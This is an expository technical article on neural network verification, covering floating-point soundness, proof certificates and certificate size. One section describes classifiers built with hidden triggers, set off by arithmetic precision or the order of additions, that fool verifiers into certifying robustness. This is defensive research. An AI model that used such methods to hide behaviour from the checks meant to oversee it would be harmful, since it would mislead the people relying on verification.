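*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of a property that holds for real numbers but fails in floating-point code. In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x grows. In single precision, it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. A verifier that reasons about real numbers would correctly prove the property, but the code would still violate it.

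Jia and Rinard, who built the solver MiniSatCS for binarised networks, showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that floating-point error can make verification results wrong for whole networks. They altered images so that a network misclassified them, although a verifier had declared the network robust to changes of that size. They also showed that someone who can choose a network's architecture or weights can make CROWN, the bound computation used in α,β-CROWN, return wrong results.

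Many verifiers now round the lower end of each computed range down and the upper end up, so that the range always contains the exact real-number result. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call this guarantee theoretical soundness. They argue that users need practical soundness, meaning that the range contains every output the deployed network may produce.

The two differ because the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. Take the sum

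1 + 1 + 16,777,216 − 16,777,216

in single precision. From left to right, every step is exact and the result is 2. If the computer starts with the large number, it loses each 1 to rounding and the result is 0. A verifier that follows the first order, with careful rounding, returns a range that contains only 2. This is correct for real numbers but wrong for a machine that uses the other order.

Graphics processors split sums among many parallel units, and the order of addition can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of images in a batch. There are over 34 million ways to add ten numbers two at a time. Szász and colleagues prove that sorting the numbers by size does not always give the smallest possible result, and they suspect that finding an order that does is NP-hard.

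### Networks built to mislead a verifier

To test verifiers, Szász's team modified a digit classifier so that it behaves normally in some computing environments and misclassifies almost everything in others. The precision of the arithmetic or the order of the additions triggers the change, not anything in the image. In PyTorch on a graphics processor, one modified network classified 98.11% of test images correctly when it processed ten at a time, and 0.11% when it processed one at a time.

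The team ran ten verifier configurations, including three of β-CROWN, on 100 images. A practically sound verifier would have reported no image as robust, because some environment always triggers the misclassification. All ten configurations failed when the trigger was precision. When the trigger was the order of additions, none failed on the easiest of three networks, six failed on the next, and all ten failed on the hardest. The hardest network never misclassified an image in the eight environments the team tried, so the danger for that network is still theoretical.

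An earlier attack by Zombori and colleagues targeted rounding errors inside the verifier. It misled three of the eight configurations for which Szász's team obtained a result, and those three all rely on an optimisation solver. Careful bound propagation protects against that attack, but not against differences in the deployed network.

How much this matters depends on where the network comes from. An honestly trained network has no hidden trigger, and rounding will usually change its answer only if two scores are almost equal. A company verifying a network from a supplier it doesn't trust has more reason to worry, because a proof about the mathematical network would not reveal a hidden trigger.

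Szász and colleagues expect that a practically sound verifier would have to make strong assumptions about the deployment environment, but they do not offer such a verifier. If the deployed program always adds in the same known order, bound propagation can follow that order with the same precision and rounding. A cruder option is to widen every range by the largest possible rounding error, which would cover all orders. In single precision, a sum of 100 numbers is off by at most about six millionths of the sum of their absolute values, whatever the order. However, the extra width would build up from layer to layer, and the precision would still have to be known.

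Jia and Rinard suggest using quantised networks. Integer additions give the same result in any order, as long as no intermediate sum overflows. This gives SAT-based methods for binarised and 8-bit networks an advantage, since a bit-exact formula describes the integer arithmetic that the device performs. General software verifiers can model the rounding in floating-point code, but they still fail on most neural network programs.

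### What a certificate contains

A mature verifier is a large program that depends on several libraries, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes proving it correct as close to infeasible. To guard against bugs, the verifier can instead output a proof that a much simpler program can check, so that only the checker has to be correct.

A false property needs no evidence beyond the counterexample. For a true property, the verifier has to show that no counterexample exists, which takes a certificate of unsatisfiability. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, describe the format that Marabou uses. It has three parts:

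- a tree that records every case split,
- for each leaf of the tree, a list of multipliers showing that the case is impossible,
- lemmas, which are tighter limits on single neurons, each with its own justification.

For the two-neuron network y = h₁ + h₂, where h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x) and x is between −1 and 1, a certificate needs only one split, on whether h₁ is active, to rule out y > 1. For the active case, it contains a lemma that h₂ must be 0 and the multipliers that lead to PICID's contradiction, x + h₂ − y = 0, which cannot hold because x is at most 1 and y is greater than 1. In the inactive case, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 1, so h₁ + h₂ cannot equal y either.

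In general, the checker multiplies each equation of a leaf by its multiplier and adds the results. This gives an equation of the form c₁v₁ + … + cₙvₙ = 0, where each variable vᵢ lies between known limits lᵢ and uᵢ. The largest value that the left side can take is

(sum of cᵢuᵢ over all positive cᵢ) + (sum of cᵢlᵢ over all negative cᵢ)

If this is below zero, the equation has no solution and the leaf is closed. The checker also confirms that the two cases of every split cover all possibilities and that each lemma follows from earlier facts. It never has to search or solve a linear program.

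Rounding errors could make the checker unreliable too. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) therefore proposes storing the multipliers as fractions and checking them in exact arithmetic. The solver can still use fast floating point, because an error in its multipliers would make the check fail instead of producing a false proof. Exact arithmetic is slower, and Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, suggest writing several checkers for the same format, some more precise and others faster.

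### How large certificates get

A tree with s splits has s + 1 leaves, and each leaf needs its own list of multipliers. Elboher, Isac and colleagues point out in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) that the number of splits can be exponential in the number of neurons, so a proof can take a lot of memory even for a small network.

For an ACAS Xu network, Marabou's encoding has about 600 equations, so each list in a proof can contain up to 600 multipliers. The average proof in the tests by Isac and colleagues contained about 302,000 lists, counting leaves and lemmas. At eight bytes per number, such a proof would take up to 1.5 gigabytes, although many of the multipliers are zero and need no space.

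Marabou records each lemma as soon as it finds it, before it is clear whether the proof will need it, so many turn out to be unnecessary. Isac's team therefore works backwards from each closed leaf, marks the lemmas its calculation used and the lemmas those relied on, and deletes the rest. A further step uses the slack in each calculation to remove lemmas that were used but not needed. In the paper's example, the left side for a leaf is at most −2, and one lemma contributes 1 to that margin. Without the lemma the maximum is −1, which is still negative, so the lemma can be deleted.

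The next table gives averages per query before and after both steps, using only the queries that every tested version settled. Proof size is the number of lists of multipliers.

| Benchmark | Neurons | Proof size | Checking time | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot navigation | 32 | 25,550 → 8,017 | 0.3 → 0.1 s | 0.55 → 0.58 s |
| Wine types | 112 | 55,343 → 34,853 | 2.7 → 1.9 s | 61 → 60 s |
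| SafeNLP (sentences) | 128 | 55,067 → 10,119 | 5.9 → 1.0 s | 14.7 → 14.9 s |
| Cersyve (control) | 65–198 | 163,592 → 51,284 | 14 → 2.6 s | 87 → 93 s |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 300 | 302,021 → 52,890 | 66 → 8 s | 266 → 295 s |
| CORA (digits) | 1,750 | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,633 → 266 s | 1,278 → 1,583 s |

Minimisation removed 37% to 82% of the lists and, at worst, made verification 24% slower. Checking a proof can take longer than finding it, as it did in the digit row before minimisation. Each list there can cover about 3,500 equations, so even a modest number of lists takes a lot of arithmetic to check.

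The memory savings matter more than the time savings. With 16 gigabytes, the original version ran out of memory on 57 of 180 aircraft queries and proved 82 properties. Deleting unused lemmas was enough to eliminate the memory failures and raise proofs to 107, although 29 queries then reached the five-hour limit. On SafeNLP, with only 2 gigabytes, both steps together reduced memory failures from 272 to 208 of 1,080 queries and raised proofs from 196 to 219. α,β-CROWN reported 433 proofs on SafeNLP in 2025, with 20 seconds per instance and no certificates.

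The networks Isac and colleagues tested are small, although they write that they included every competition benchmark on which the proof-producing Marabou scales reasonably. The largest has 1,750 neurons. VGG-16, for which α,β-CROWN reported 17 proofs in 2025, has 3.2 million in its first layer alone.

It should be possible to extend certificates to bound propagation, because the lines that enclose each neuron are also linear inequalities. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* proposes that each propagation step write its own small certificate, which the checker can combine with the others. But Isac's team expects this to be harder than certifying case splits, since the checker must also confirm every line that encloses a nonlinear function. Long searches would also produce very large certificates. The fastest α,β-CROWN run on the simulated drone controller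 took 1.1 billion subproblems. At one kilobyte per subproblem, the certificate would be about a terabyte.

### What SAT solvers already do

The SAT community routinely checks proofs. A solver writes each clause it learns to a log, and a separate program checks the clauses one by one. For the three-pixel classifier with one flipped pixel, the log needs only the clause ¬x₁. The checker assumes x₁ is true, propagates and reaches a contradiction, so the clause is valid. It then propagates from ¬x₁, reaches another contradiction and accepts the formula as unsatisfiable. Every value is true or false, so there are no rounding errors. Standard log formats let one checker work with many solvers.

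The SAT Competition requires a confirmed proof for every "unsatisfiable" verdict, even though proof size is a burden in SAT solving too. The neural network verification competition accepts a "proven" verdict without a proof unless another tool finds a counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal. If the organisers required them now, most large-network results would probably disappear from the score tables.

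Checking catches errors, such as those in PICID's two rejected proofs on Cersyve. In the minimisation experiments, one aircraft query sometimes produced a proof that failed the check, which Isac and colleagues attribute to numerical instability in Marabou. They used Marabou's built-in checker, which is less independent than one would like because it is part of the program that produces the proofs. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* reports a certified checker for Marabou's proofs, one that its developers have proved correct, and it is the first for neural network verification. Isac's team still lists extending it to the proofs of lemmas as future work.

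Even a perfect checker does not check whether the equations or clauses represent the network correctly. If the program that translated the network made a mistake, the certificate proves something about a different network. A certificate in exact arithmetic also applies only to the network as defined mathematically, so it does not establish what floating-point hardware will compute. Binarised networks come closest to avoiding all these problems. Their arithmetic is almost entirely in integers, and an independent checker confirmed nearly all of CryptoMiniSat-BNN's proofs, though only for small networks.
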